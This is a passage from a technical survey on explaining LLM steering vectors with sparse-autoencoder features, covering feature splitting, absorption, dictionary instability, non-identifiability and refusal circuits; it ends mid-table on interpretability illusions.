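*Extracting SAE task features for in-context learning* proposes a test of its own method, because a tuned vector could reduce the loss by an unusual route while its features happen to look relevant. Earlier researchers had found this illusion when patching subspaces of activations. In cleaning, the loss determines both which features stay and how much of each to use. In the test, a person instead picks the interpretable features from their labels, then tunes only their weights and measures the loss.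 If the loss stays low, the vector can do without the dense features. If it rises, the dense features were contributing something that the labels don't describe.

No one seems to have run this test on task vectors. The closest experiment is in *SAE-SSV*, where He, Jin and colleagues (2025) steered models towards positive sentiment, right-leaning politics and false statements. They chose 128 features by how well each separated positive from negative texts, then used classifiers to narrow the list. Finally, they tuned the weights of the features that remained and held all other weights at zero.

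In Llama 3.1 8B, 12.3% of outputs had positive sentiment without any edit, 13.7% with the chosen features and untrained weights, and 63.2% with the same features and trained weights. If we treat the untrained vector as the original, the recovered effect is 36, but this number means little because the denominator is so small. The comparison still shows that a list of features predicts little about an edit's effect without the weights.

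Some of the jump may simply come from a stronger push. In the loss that He and colleagues minimise, one pair of terms rewards closeness to the average positive text and distance from the average negative one. Write z' for the feature strengths after the edit, and μ+ and μ− for the two averages. Then

‖z' − μ+‖² − ‖z' − μ−‖² = −2 z'·(μ+ − μ−) + constant

This expression has no minimum, because it keeps decreasing as the vector moves further along μ+ − μ−. The search starts in that same direction, restricted to the chosen features. Only the other terms, which penalise degraded text and large weights, can stop the vector from growing. It starts with length 1, and after training its ten largest weights alone have a length of about 9. When He and colleagues removed the penalty for degraded text, 43.3% of the outputs were incoherent or otherwise unusable and success fell to 28.6%.

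Someone choosing features by their labels also wouldn't have picked some of the most heavily weighted ones. The largest weight, −6.76, belongs to a feature for negative sentiments towards film characters, which makes sense because the training texts were film reviews. But the fourth largest belongs to a feature for punctuation and the sixth to one for legal injunctions. He and colleagues had selected these features statistically, and tuning then gave them substantial weights. They report no run with the same number of random features, so it is unclear how much the result depended on the selection.

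*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) solves a linear version of the problem exactly. Given a chosen set of features and a target direction u, it looks for the vector of length 1, built only from those features, that has the largest dot product with u. Up to its length, the answer is

u − ν(WWᵀ + νI)⁻¹u

where the columns of W are the chosen feature directions and ν is a constant that keeps the calculation stable. When ν is very small, this is the part of u that the chosen features can express.

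If u is the gradient of the behaviour, the best vector depends only on that gradient and the chosen features, so two different edits with the same list of features would get the same tuned vector. If hand-picked features passed the proposed test, this would show that they are enough to produce the behaviour, but not that v produces it through them. Testing that would require keeping the features' weights in v.

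### Vectors changed on purpose

Most later methods are open about building a new vector, as He and colleagues are, though some also make claims about what was wrong with the old one. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, started from difference vectors made with only 50 pairs of examples, for sycophancy, corrigibility and three other behaviours in Llama 3 8B Instruct. They encoded the examples and listed the features that were stronger on the positive ones. A language model read the labels and judged on average 104 features to be irrelevant to the behaviour and about 8 to be relevant. The refined vector is

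v' = α₁v − α₂v_noise + α₃v_useful

where v_noise combines the irrelevant features. The vector v_useful combines about ten further features, which were not on the list but have labels similar to those of the relevant ones. Wang and colleagues tuned the three multipliers and the number of added features separately for each behaviour.

On average, the original vectors produced the intended behaviour in 45.6% of answers and the refined ones in 56.4%. Only removing features gave 49.2%, and only adding them gave 52.8%. With 50 test questions for each of the five behaviours, removal alone gained 9 answers out of 250 and addition alone gained 18. Wang and colleagues conclude that the original vectors contained noise and missed relevant features. The larger gain came from adding features that weren't on the original list, so most of the improvement doesn't come from uncovering something already in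 v.

The subtraction can also remove more of an irrelevant feature than v contains. The method weights each irrelevant feature by its average strength on the positive examples, but v contains the difference between the positive and negative examples. A feature that is almost equally strong on both contributes little to v, yet the method subtracts a lot of it. The refined vector can therefore suppress that feature, which the original vector never did.

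Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, describe their method as filtering out noise, but it works by amplification. They score each feature by how reliably it separates positive from negative examples. They multiply the activations of the top k features by a factor m, decode, add back the SAE's error, and compute the steering vector afresh. For a vector made by subtracting averages, this amounts to

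v' = v + (m − 1) Σ w_j d_j

where the sum runs over the top k features and w_j is the difference in feature j's average strength between the two sets of examples. Everything in v is still there, including the supposed noise. It only makes up a smaller share of a longer vector.

Zhao and colleagues tried values of m from 10 to 100 and values of k from 50 to 50,000. In Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate rose by 2 to 16 percentage points, depending on the concept and on how they made the original vector. They used 50 prompts for each concept, so a gain of 2 points is one more successful answer. To check that the other features were noise, they amplified those instead. This usually reduced success, but in some cases the vectors steered about as well as before. They suggest that an SAE may spread a concept over many features, some of which fall outside the top k. If so, a feature that their method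 treats as noise can contribute to the original vector's effect.

The feature list in the method of Soo and colleagues has a different role, since it states which features the edit *should* activate. The step that turns this list into a vector comes from *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024), which fits a linear map from steering vectors to the changes in feature activations that they cause:

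y = xM + b

Here x is a steering vector and y is the predicted change in every feature. For a list of desired changes t, Soo and colleagues compute

v' = Mt/‖Mt‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖

The second term subtracts changes that the map predicts for any steering vector. The new vector is a sum of directions from M. These directions needn't match the decoder directions of the listed features, so the labels describe the vector's intended effect rather than its components.

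One could solve the linear equations for the vector whose effects, according to the map, come closest to the desired changes t, but the formula doesn't do this. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* tried this solution with a single target feature, and the resulting vector steered worse than the formula's on all nine tasks. For weddings it scored 0.06, compared with 0.54 for the formula.

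Soo and colleagues also dropped every feature that was stronger on the negative examples, because including such features often made steering worse. The remaining list therefore has the same gap as the encoder's and can't be a full account of the difference vector. Some of the remaining labels also don't make sense. For praise, the feature with the largest target value is about sentence openings and transitional phrases, and the fifth is about mathematical notation. Soo and colleagues call their vectors interpretable because a user can see which features they target. They don't claim to explain the difference vectors that theirs replace.

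## Feature splitting and the choice of dictionary

An explanation can only use the features in its dictionary, and another dictionary for the same layer may contain different ones. A common reason is *feature splitting*, in which a larger dictionary divides one broad feature into several narrower ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites an early example in which a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, became three features in a larger SAE, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. A reader who keeps only one of the narrower features gets a vector that has a different effect from the original edit.

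### One edit in two dictionaries

Suppose that a small dictionary has a feature for mathematics, with direction c = (1, 0). A larger dictionary replaces it with a feature for algebra and a feature for geometry:

d1 = (0.8, 0.6) and d2 = (0.8, −0.6)

The first axis is what algebra and geometry share, and the second is what separates them. The edit is v = c, so it makes text more mathematical without favouring either subject. The small dictionary explains it exactly with one label. The larger one also explains it exactly, because the sideways parts cancel:

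c = 0.625 d1 + 0.625 d2

If the reader wants only one feature from the larger dictionary, the best weight for d1 is its dot product with v, which is 0.8. This gives 0.8 d1 = (0.64, 0.48) and leaves a remainder of (0.36, −0.48), which has length 0.6.

| Explanation | Push towards mathematics | Push towards algebra, away from geometry |
|---|---|---|
| c | 1 | 0 |
| 0.625 d1 + 0.625 d2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 d1 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
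| 1.25 d1 | 1 | 0.75 |

The last row shows the result of tuning the weight until the text is as mathematical as it is with v. This raises the recovered effect on that measure to 1 but also increases the side effect.

The label is also arbitrary, since d2 fits v exactly as well as d1. If noise in the prompts turned v into (1, 0.01), the solver would pick algebra, and for (1, −0.01) it would pick geometry.

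Listing more fragments reduces the sideways push, but slowly. Suppose ten fragments are spread evenly around the concept direction c, each with a cosine of 0.8 to it. If an edit uses three of them with equal weights, scaled to give the full push along c, it still pushes sideways by 0.38 times that amount. The two wedding features that Conmy and Nanda found may be such fragments, but nobody has checked.

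A dictionary can split a concept into narrower features that are not real parts of it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a test by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with two clusters. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed features scored better on the usual training objective than the best two-feature dictionary, over a wide range of sparsity penalties. So finding separate features for algebra and geometry is weak evidence that the model treats them separately.

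### Absorption

Splitting is closely related to *absorption*, in which a general feature is inactive wherever a more specific one is active. The standard example is a feature for words that start with S. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, this feature identifies such words fairly well but is inactive on "short", where a feature for that word is active instead.

Absorption occurs because it reduces the number of active features without making the reconstruction less accurate. Let w1 be the direction for "starts with S" and w2 the direction for whatever else is distinctive about "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular. An ordinary S-word has the activation w1, and "short" has w1 + w2. A dictionary with the directions w1 and w2 needs two active features on "short". A dictionary with the directions w1 and w1 + w2 needs only one, and it also reconstructs both activations exactly. The sum of the strengths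 on "short" falls from 2 to 1. If training forces every direction to have length 1, the single feature needs a strength of 1.41, still less than 2. Training therefore favors absorption whether the objective penalizes the number of active features or the sum of their strengths.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also describes how Chanin and colleagues tested the example in the model. Switching off the feature for "short" on that word lowered the score of the correct first letter by more than 6, relative to the average of the wrong letters. No other feature changed it by as much as 0.5. The "short" feature has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction for the letter, and the effect vanished when the researchers removed that component. Across many SAEs, the average absorption rate reached about 0.35 and was higher in larger and sparser dictionaries. These rates depend on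 hand-set thresholds and were measured only on spelling, so absorption could be more or less common among features for refusal or deception.

Splitting and absorption cause different problems for an edit that uses only the general feature. When a dictionary has split a concept, it may contain no general feature, leaving only fragments that also push the activation sideways. Taking the general feature from a smaller dictionary avoids this when the edit concerns the whole concept. When the edit concerns only part of the concept, the general feature is too broad. For v = d1, the best approximation using only c is 0.8c = (0.8, 0), which loses everything that distinguished algebra from geometry.

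With absorption, the general feature exists and its direction may be perfectly good. In the example it is still w1, so adding it has its normal effect even on "short". What goes wrong is the weight. Suppose that half of the positive prompts behind an edit contain ordinary S-words, the other half contain "short", and the negative prompts contain neither and have activation zero. Then

v = w1 + 0.5 w2

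Encoding the prompts and subtracting gives different weights in the two dictionaries:

without absorption: v = 1 · w1 + 0.5 · w2

with absorption: v = 0.5 · w1 + 0.5 · (w1 + w2)

Both explanations are exact, but an edit that keeps only the general feature has the full push towards S-words if the dictionary has no absorption, and only half of it if the dictionary does. The other half is in the feature labelled "short", where few readers would look for it.

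Absorption does more harm when the edit reduces a feature through the encoder. Setting "starts with S" to zero changes nothing on "short" because the feature is already zero there, so w1 stays in the activation. If a general feature for deception were inactive on flattery for the same reason, setting it to zero would leave the deceptive part of flattery unchanged.

### Choosing features by score

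Methods that steer with the k highest-scoring features can miss parts of a split concept, because some fragments may rank low even though they would steer as well as those that rank high. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (August 2026) tests how much this matters for making a model's text more positive, making it less toxic, and controlling whether the model follows the prompt or what it learned in training when the two conflict.

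The researchers varied the number of features, k, from 100 to 1,500 with four ways of scoring features, in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B. Success usually rose quickly at first and then levelled off or fell, and it did not rise steadily with k for any of the methods. They then fixed k at 100, kept the top 50 features, and drew the other 50 at random from those ranked between 50 and 150. Over 32 draws, some of these sets beat the 100 top-ranked features.

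This is weaker evidence against ranking than it may seem, because half of each set was not chosen at random, the other half came from features that still ranked high among tens of thousands, and the best of 32 noisy results will often beat a single comparison result. Still, it suggests that a feature's rank near the cutoff is a poor guide to how much it contributes to steering.

The researchers' remedy is to go down the ranking and, for each core feature, add the features whose directions are most similar to it, provided they also rank fairly high. They multiply each added neighbour's weight by its cosine with the closest core feature and keep the total number of features at k. For detoxification in Llama 2 7B, with features ranked by difference in average strength, success rose from 80.80% to 85.30%. The other gains ranged from 0.02 to 4.21 percentage points on detoxification and from 0.08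 to about 3 points on the other two tasks. In the larger Gemma 3 12B, most settings improved by a point or two at most, and one got slightly worse.

Neighbouring features help a little, but it isn't clear that this is because they are fragments of one concept. A good test is to replace them with random features. In this test on Gemma 2 2B, neighbours gave 70.22% and random features 66.97%. However, the baseline there was 68.57%, compared with 73.77% in the main results for what seems to be the same setting.

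The examples of neighbouring features are also mixed, and in this sample similar directions were a poor guide to similar labels. A feature for frustration and anger has neighbours for profanity and strong negative emotion. These look like fragments of one concept, but the cosines are only about 0.2. The most similar pair in the published examples, with a cosine of 0.54, is a feature about differing values in relationships and one about women's health in the workplace.

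### Dictionaries of different sizes

A larger dictionary divides up the features of a smaller one and also adds information the smaller one lacks. Leask and colleagues compared SAEs for GPT-2 small with between 768 and 98,304 features by moving features from one SAE to another. They took a feature from the larger SAE to carry new information if adding it improved the smaller SAE's reconstructions. A feature that made the reconstructions worse overlapped with existing ones, so they could use it to replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE instead of adding it alongside them.

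They found many features of both kinds. For instance, the SAE with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", and the nearest feature in the SAE with 768 had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. The smaller SAE's error was 2.70 where the "make sure" feature was inactive and 3.29 where it was active. The larger SAE's error rose less, from 2.23 to 2.52. An edit towards "make sure" would therefore leave a large remainder in the smaller dictionary, however well the solver worked.

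Larger dictionaries also *combine* concepts. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can represent every coloured shape with six features, two of them active at a time. A larger SAE can have a feature for each of the nine combinations, such as "blue square", so only one needs to be active at a time, which lowers the sparsity penalty.

Combined features have an odd consequence for edits. Suppose that the direction for each coloured shape is the colour's direction plus the shape's, and that the edit makes things blue instead of red. Then

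blue − red = (blue square) − (red square) = (blue circle) − (red circle) = (blue triangle) − (red triangle)

With the nine-feature dictionary, the edit therefore has three exact explanations of equal length. Each involves a shape, although the edit has nothing to do with shapes, and there is no reason for a solver to select one over another.

Leask and colleagues tested whether real features are combinations by training a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The second SAE had 2,304 features, about four of them active at a time, and explained 55.47% of the variance in those directions. It broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given the descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20%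 for guessing.

An edit that one dictionary explains as "Einstein" might therefore appear in another as "scientist", "German" and "famous person", which would lead a reader to expect different side effects. An effect related to the capital E would probably surprise readers of either list. But the decomposition leaves nearly half of the variance unexplained, and Leask and colleagues applied it to the dictionary's own directions, not to steering vectors. It is unknown how often two dictionaries explain an actual edit this differently.

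### Dictionaries from different random seeds

Even two SAEs of the same size, trained on the same data, can learn different features if their weights start from different random values. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired each feature in one SAE with its closest match in another and counted the pair as shared if both the encoder and the decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30% of features were shared between SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% between SAEs with about 33,000 features trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M. Among nine Pythia SAEs trained from different seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

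Some of these unmatched features had good labels. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. Its nearest counterpart in the other SAE concerned characters inside longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two was about 0.1. So a clear and accurate label doesn't show that another training run would have found the same feature.

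The threshold of 0.7 is also lenient for edits. In the mathematics example, c and d1 have a cosine of 0.8 and would count as the same feature, yet replacing one with the other leaves an error of 0.6. At a cosine of exactly 0.7, about half of the squared length is left over. Single features taken from two dictionaries that agree well by this standard can therefore give noticeably different edits.

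How much SAEs disagree depends on how researchers train them. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs overlap less when they have larger dictionaries or more active features, and more when they are trained longer. SAEs trained with a penalty on the sum of feature strengths agreed more than *TopK* SAEs, which keep only the k strongest features, where k is fixed. These effects may explain why Leask and colleagues found a match for 94% of features between two SAEs with only 3,072 features each, in a control reported in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

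The most detailed study of seeds makes the disagreement look less serious. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 features each. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable features tended to activate on superficial patterns such as punctuation and word fragments. Removing them did little damage to the reconstructions or the model's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to compensate for the unstable ones activating less often.

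The unstable features weren't random, since together they occupied much the same region of activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 features shared a single plane. SAEs found the plane each time but divided it up differently, much as one can describe the same position on a map using north and east axes or axes turned by 30 degrees.

If an edit lies in such a region, two dictionaries could both closely reconstruct the same vector but give it entirely different labels. However, the finding that unstable features matter little comes from ordinary text, where they are rarely active. A steering vector can push hard along a direction that ordinary text seldom uses, so it would be risky to drop unstable features from an explanation based on that finding alone.

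Training dozens of SAEs to check feature stability takes a lot of compute. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) show that a single SAE is largely enough to predict it. They first compared SAEs trained with three different seeds for Pythia 70M, each with 8,192 features. With 64 features active at a time, 64% of features had a match in both other runs. This fell to 56% with 128 active and 3% with 256. With 256, most features were almost never active, but even among the rest only about 16% were stable.

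Lim and colleagues then predicted stability from six simple statistics, including how often a feature is active and how similar its direction is to those of its nearest neighbours. Given one stable and one unstable feature, the prediction ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time, compared with 61% for frequency alone. The best single predictor was crowding, and features with many similar neighbours were more likely to recur, the opposite of what they had expected. The fragments of a split concept should usually have similar neighbours, so splitting may often be reproducible rather than an accident of one run, although they didn't measure splitting itself.

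Measuring stability also reveals a problem that labels miss. Earlier tests showed that SAEs trained on a model with random weights can still get good labels, but Gerasimov and colleagues found that few of these SAEs' features recur across seeds. A researcher who explains an edit could report the same kind of check for the features on the list, and can now estimate their stability with little compute.

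### Training dictionaries that split less

The usual objectives reward absorption, so one can try changing the objective. In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that the problem comes from measuring sparsity on each token separately, and they add a penalty computed over a whole batch of tokens.

In a simple example, ten words start with S, nine ordinary ones and "short", and all feature directions have length 1. If the SAE keeps the general feature ("starts with S") separate from the specific one ("short"), the general feature has strength 1 on all ten words and the specific feature has strength 1 on "short". If the specific feature absorbs the general one, the general feature is active only on the nine ordinary words and the specific feature has strength 1.41 on "short".

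| Measure | Separate features | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of all strengths | 10 + 1 = 11 | 9 + 1.41 = 10.41 |
| Each feature's root of summed squares, added up | 3.16 + 1 = 4.16 | 3 + 1.41 = 4.41 |

Absorption lowers the usual penalty on the sum of strengths but raises the batch measure. C2R applies the batch measure to each feature and its nearest neighbour, and multiplies it by the squared cosine between their directions so that unrelated features don't merge. The proof that this works requires the general feature to be active often enough without the specific one, which held for 88.1% of the absorbed pairs the researchers checked.

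Over five training runs on Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 features, C2R reduced the absorption rate from 0.191 to 0.066 and preserved the model's predictions as well as before. Splitting, measured by the number of features needed to recognise a word's first letter, fell only from 1.10 to 1.04, with overlapping error ranges, and didn't change in Qwen3-8B. A rival design, the Matryoshka SAE, trains nested groups of features so that the smallest group must give a rough reconstruction on its own. It had even less absorption, at 0.036, but preserved the model's predictions slightly less well.

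C2R therefore convincingly reduces absorption, at least in spelling, but its effect on splitting is less clear. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that it might also merge concepts that the model keeps apart but stores in similar directions. They don't use their dictionaries to explain steering vectors, so it is not yet known whether less absorption makes such explanations more faithful.

### When several explanations are all correct

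A natural reply is that descriptions at different levels of detail can all be true. Someone who says a lecture was about mathematics doesn't contradict someone who says it was about algebra and geometry. Similarly, Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition", and Leask and colleagues advise trying dictionaries of several sizes and using whichever suits the task.

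Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, formalize this idea by treating a concept as a set of inputs and a feature as the set of inputs on which it is active. Concepts and features can then match many-to-many. In their illustration, three features are active on all pictures of tigers, and one of the three is also active on cars. Requiring several features to be active at once picks out a smaller set of inputs, so groups of features can be arranged from general to specific, and no single level is the right one.

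The reply is sound when an explanation of an edit is complete. "Mathematics" and "algebra and geometry in equal parts" leave no remainder, so they describe the same edit. When two explanations leave small but different remainders, steering with the vector each one describes will show whether the difference matters.

The reply fails once someone shortens the list to "algebra". That label wrongly implies that the edit v = c favours algebra over geometry, so it is not a coarser or finer account of the edit. The vector 0.8 d1, by contrast, does favour algebra. The error is easy to miss because the label is relevant and the edit does make the text more mathematical, but a test on geometry prompts would expose it.

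Absorption is harder to explain as a difference in level of detail, because a label such as "starts with S" is false of a feature that doesn't activate on "short", whatever level of description we choose. Zhang and colleagues' framework can represent this exception because it compares sets of inputs, but it doesn't cover the effect of adding a feature's direction to the model's activations.

Being able to choose a dictionary also makes it easier to find a pleasing explanation by luck. If a researcher tries ten dictionaries and reports the shortest and clearest list of features, the comparison with random vectors should use the same ten dictionaries and keep the best list for each vector.

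## Different vectors with the same measured effect

Suppose adding v-hat changes the model exactly as much as adding v, so the recovered effect is 1 and the explanation passes the behavioural test. Many different vectors can have the same measured effect, and they don't all work through the same parts of the model, so passing the test doesn't show that the edit works through the listed features.

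### Directions that the measure doesn't register

The basic argument is a short piece of linear algebra. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* starts from the linear estimate for small edits. Write J for the matrix of derivatives of the model's next-token scores with respect to the activation, so that adding v changes the scores by about Jv. If some vector n satisfies Jn = 0, then

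J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

and v + n has the same estimated effect as v. So does v plus any multiple of n, which means that a single such direction gives infinitely many equivalents. Statisticians call a quantity *non-identifiable* when the observations can't pin it down.

The paper's proposition applies to a researcher who can read and change the activations at one layer and puts no further constraints on the vector. Its assumptions are that the functions involved are differentiable almost everywhere, the prompts are varied enough to bring out differences in the trait, and J has rank at least 1, so that steering can have some effect. The conclusion is that for every v, infinitely many vectors that aren't multiples of v are equivalent to it under the linear estimate.

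The three assumptions aren't quite enough to prove this, because the proof also needs a direction n that J sends to zero, and a rank of at least 1 doesn't guarantee one. Since J depends on the prompt, it would have to send the same n to zero for every prompt. To show that most directions are inert, the paper collects activations on 200 prompts. They vary noticeably in only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and in 116–139 of 2,048 in Qwen2.5 3B Instruct. But this doesn't measure which directions affect the later layers, and the paper acknowledges that it hasn't verified that these are the same directions in which activations vary. With one activation per prompt, 200 prompts also couldn't reveal variation in more than 200 dimensions. There is also some evidence against fully inert directions. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*,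 found no direction in the residual stream after layer 8 of GPT-2 Small that has no effect on any later component.

A more modest argument avoids these problems, and it is enough to cause trouble for feature explanations. Researchers seldom compare all the next-token scores. They usually measure one number per prompt, such as the log-odds of refusal, on N test prompts. Each of these numbers has its own gradient g_i, and for small edits another vector v' matches v on all of them if

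g_i · (v' − v) = 0 for every i from 1 to N

Matching v's measured effect on N prompts gives N equations, with one unknown for each entry of the activation. With 100 prompts and 4,096 entries, the vectors that match v form a space of at least 3,996 dimensions. More prompts and measures can shrink this space, but a typical steering experiment has far too few to leave only v.

### How well the prediction holds up

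The non-identifiability paper tests its prediction in the same two models on five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, it computes v from 50 pairs of prompts. It then steers the model on 100 new prompts with either v or v plus a random vector perpendicular to v, and classifiers score the answers for the trait. It reports Cohen's d, the difference between the two average scores divided by the spread of the scores, and treats values below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, d averaged 0.119 in Llama and 0.131 in Qwen. With 50, seven of the ten averages were below 0.2, and the highest was 0.291, for sentiment in Qwen.

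The paper also compares each v with a second vector, the direction in which the activations on the same prompts vary most, and the result was similar. The cosine similarities between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet d never exceeded 0.252. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors point in partly opposite directions, and d was 0.19. However, d compares the two edited models with each other, so it would also be small if neither vector had much effect.

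The match was worse in one experiment, which compared prompts of different topics and genres. On prompts like those used to make the vector, Cohen's d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. The paper attributes this to noisier classifier scores for these traits, but that explanation is doubtful because Cohen's d divides by the spread of the scores, so extra noise should tend to lower it.

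The next-token scores reveal more than the traits do. In Qwen, adding a random perpendicular vector as long as v, on top of v, moved these scores 85–105% as far as v itself had. In Llama the range was 54–84%. The paper emphasises that *replacing* v with a random vector of the same length moved the scores further still. Adding the perpendicular vector moved them 0.47–0.73 times as far as the replacement did. But a random vector of that length is about 1.41 times as far from v as v plus a perpendicular vector is. A model that responded equally to all directions would therefore give a ratio of about 0.71, and Qwen's ratios were 0.67–0.73.

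In Qwen, the perpendicular vectors changed the model's predictions a great deal, but the trait classifiers mostly didn't detect the change. This supports the claim that different vectors can match on a few chosen measures, but not the stronger claim that their outputs are the same.

The paper states that it covers only two models, middle layers and five traits, and that it proves its result only for the linear estimate. It also leaves open whether extra constraints, such as sparsity, would make the vector identifiable. Feature explanations impose this kind of constraint because they use only a few features from a fixed dictionary.

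### What a match does and doesn't establish

If the remainder r lies in directions that don't affect the behaviour, a short explanation can leave it out without changing the edit's effect, however long r is. This is probably why Gao and colleagues could keep nearly all of an edit's effect with 15% of its squared length.

Whether a remainder is harmless depends on the prompts. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes edits whose side effects appear only when the context changes. In a small network constructed for the paper, an edit changes the answer from B to A, as intended. The network also receives a number from the context. The edited network answers A when this number is below 0.75 and C when it is above 0.75. Without the edit, the network answers C only when the number is above 1.25. Tests in which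 the number stayed below 0.75 would miss this side effect. Grant and colleagues point out that ruling out such effects would require testing every possible context, which is infeasible.

A behavioural match also doesn't identify a unique list of features. Suppose one unit of feature P raises refusals by 2 points and leaves formality unchanged. Feature Q raises both by 1, and feature S lowers refusals by 1 and raises formality by 1. If the edit is v = P, then 2Q matches it on refusals but makes the text more formal, so measuring formality would distinguish them. But Q − S matches v on both measures, and it would take a third measure to tell them apart. These features can all come from one dictionary, so the problem would remain even if every dictionary contained the same features.

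Sparsity helps here because it favours P over Q − S. It doesn't help when two features have the same effect per unit. A shorter list of features also isn't always correct, as with the feature for legal warnings that stood in for two others.

How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) suggests that steering may only require knowing the subspace in which a concept lies, while editing a model's knowledge requires identifying the individual elements. Someone who only wants an edit that works can accept any list of features that passes the tests, but claiming that the edit works by activating P, and not Q, requires evidence from inside the model.

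### Different refusal vectors, nearly the same circuit

*What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) provides evidence of this kind for refusal. It traces how vectors that control refusal act inside Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. The paper treats a model as a network of attention heads, which copy information between tokens, and MLPs, which process each token separately. Each edge in the network carries the output of one component to the input of another.

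To estimate how much each edge matters, Cheng and colleagues run the model on the same text with and without the edit. Wherever the two runs predict different next tokens, they estimate how much the change in each edge contributes to the difference. They then keep the most important edges at their edited values and set the rest to their unedited values. The score for the resulting circuit has the same form as the recovered effect. About 10% of the edges recovered 85% of the effect in Gemma, as did 11% in Llama and 8% in Qwen. The edges outside the circuit recovered almost nothing on their own.

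Three ways of making the vector were compared in Gemma and Llama: subtracting average activations, training it to make the desired responses more probable, and training it on pairs of contrasting responses. The resulting vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10–0.42, yet their circuits overlapped by about 90% or more, counted as the share of the smaller circuit's edges that also belong to the larger one. A circuit found with one vector also recovered most of another vector's effect, while random circuits of twice the size recovered less than 10%.

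This is a good argument for explaining an edit by what it does in later layers. Three vectors this far apart could easily get three different lists of features, and a reader couldn't tell from these that the vectors do nearly the same thing. A description of the circuit would make that obvious.

Some overlap is unsurprising because all three vectors act at the same layer and lead to similar answers, so their effects must converge. Cheng and colleagues also compare the edits with one another, which leaves open whether the model's own refusals use this circuit. They acknowledge that refusal may be an unusually simple case.

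Cheng and colleagues then tested which parts of the circuit carry the effect. An attention head's scores determine which tokens it reads from, and its values determine what it copies from them. When they froze all the attention scores at their unedited values, the vector's success at changing whether the model refuses fell by only 8.83% on average. Freezing the values instead reduced it by 64%. Removing only the vector's direct contribution to the values reduced it by 47%, and removing its direct contribution to the MLPs reduced it by 45%. The vector works mainly by changing what the heads copy and what the MLPs compute, and little of its effect comes from changing which tokens the heads read from.

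The part that goes through the values can be written down exactly, up to a positive factor that depends on the prompt. For head h, it is

v_h = (v ⊙ γ) W_h

where γ is a list of fixed scaling factors that multiply the entries of v one by one, and W_h is the matrix that the head applies to what it copies. Everything in this formula comes from the vector and the model's weights, so v_h is the same for every prompt. Cheng and colleagues compared each v_h with the directions that stand for words at the model's output. One of the trained vectors for Gemma is unreadable when one compares it with these directions itself, as the closest matches include "httphttps". After a certain head in layer 16 has processed it, the closest matches include "prohibition" and "forbidding".

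These words are a selection from each head's top 20, so they look tidier than the full lists. The method also leaves out the MLPs, which account for much of the effect. Still, a vector with no readable content of its own can have a readable effect one step later, which an explanation of the vector alone would miss.

Finally, Cheng and colleagues set about 85% of the vectors' entries to zero in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama, and still kept most of the effect. The remaining entries overlapped between the three vectors more than chance would predict. This overlap is weaker evidence of a common core than it seems, because the method keeps the entries to which the refusal measure is most sensitive. That sensitivity depends mostly on the later layers, so even three vectors with nothing in common would probably keep similar entries.

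### A pathway the model doesn't normally use

In the refusal study, different vectors had the same effect through nearly the same circuit. But an edit can also produce the right behaviour through a part of the model that normally plays no role in it. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. They study it in *subspace patching*, where a researcher runs the model on two inputs and replaces the component of the first run's activation along one direction with the component from the second run. If the output changes as though the input had changed, the researcher would naturally conclude that the direction carries the relevant information.

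Their example is a network with one input x, three hidden units and one output:

hidden activation = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 · h1 + 2 · h2 + 1 · h3 = x

The first unit copies the input but has no effect on the output. The second would strongly affect the output, but it is always zero. Only the third passes the input on to the output. The network is then run on x = 1 with values patched in from x = 5, where the hidden activation is (5, 0, 5).

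| Direction patched | Hidden activation afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First and second units, mixed equally | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

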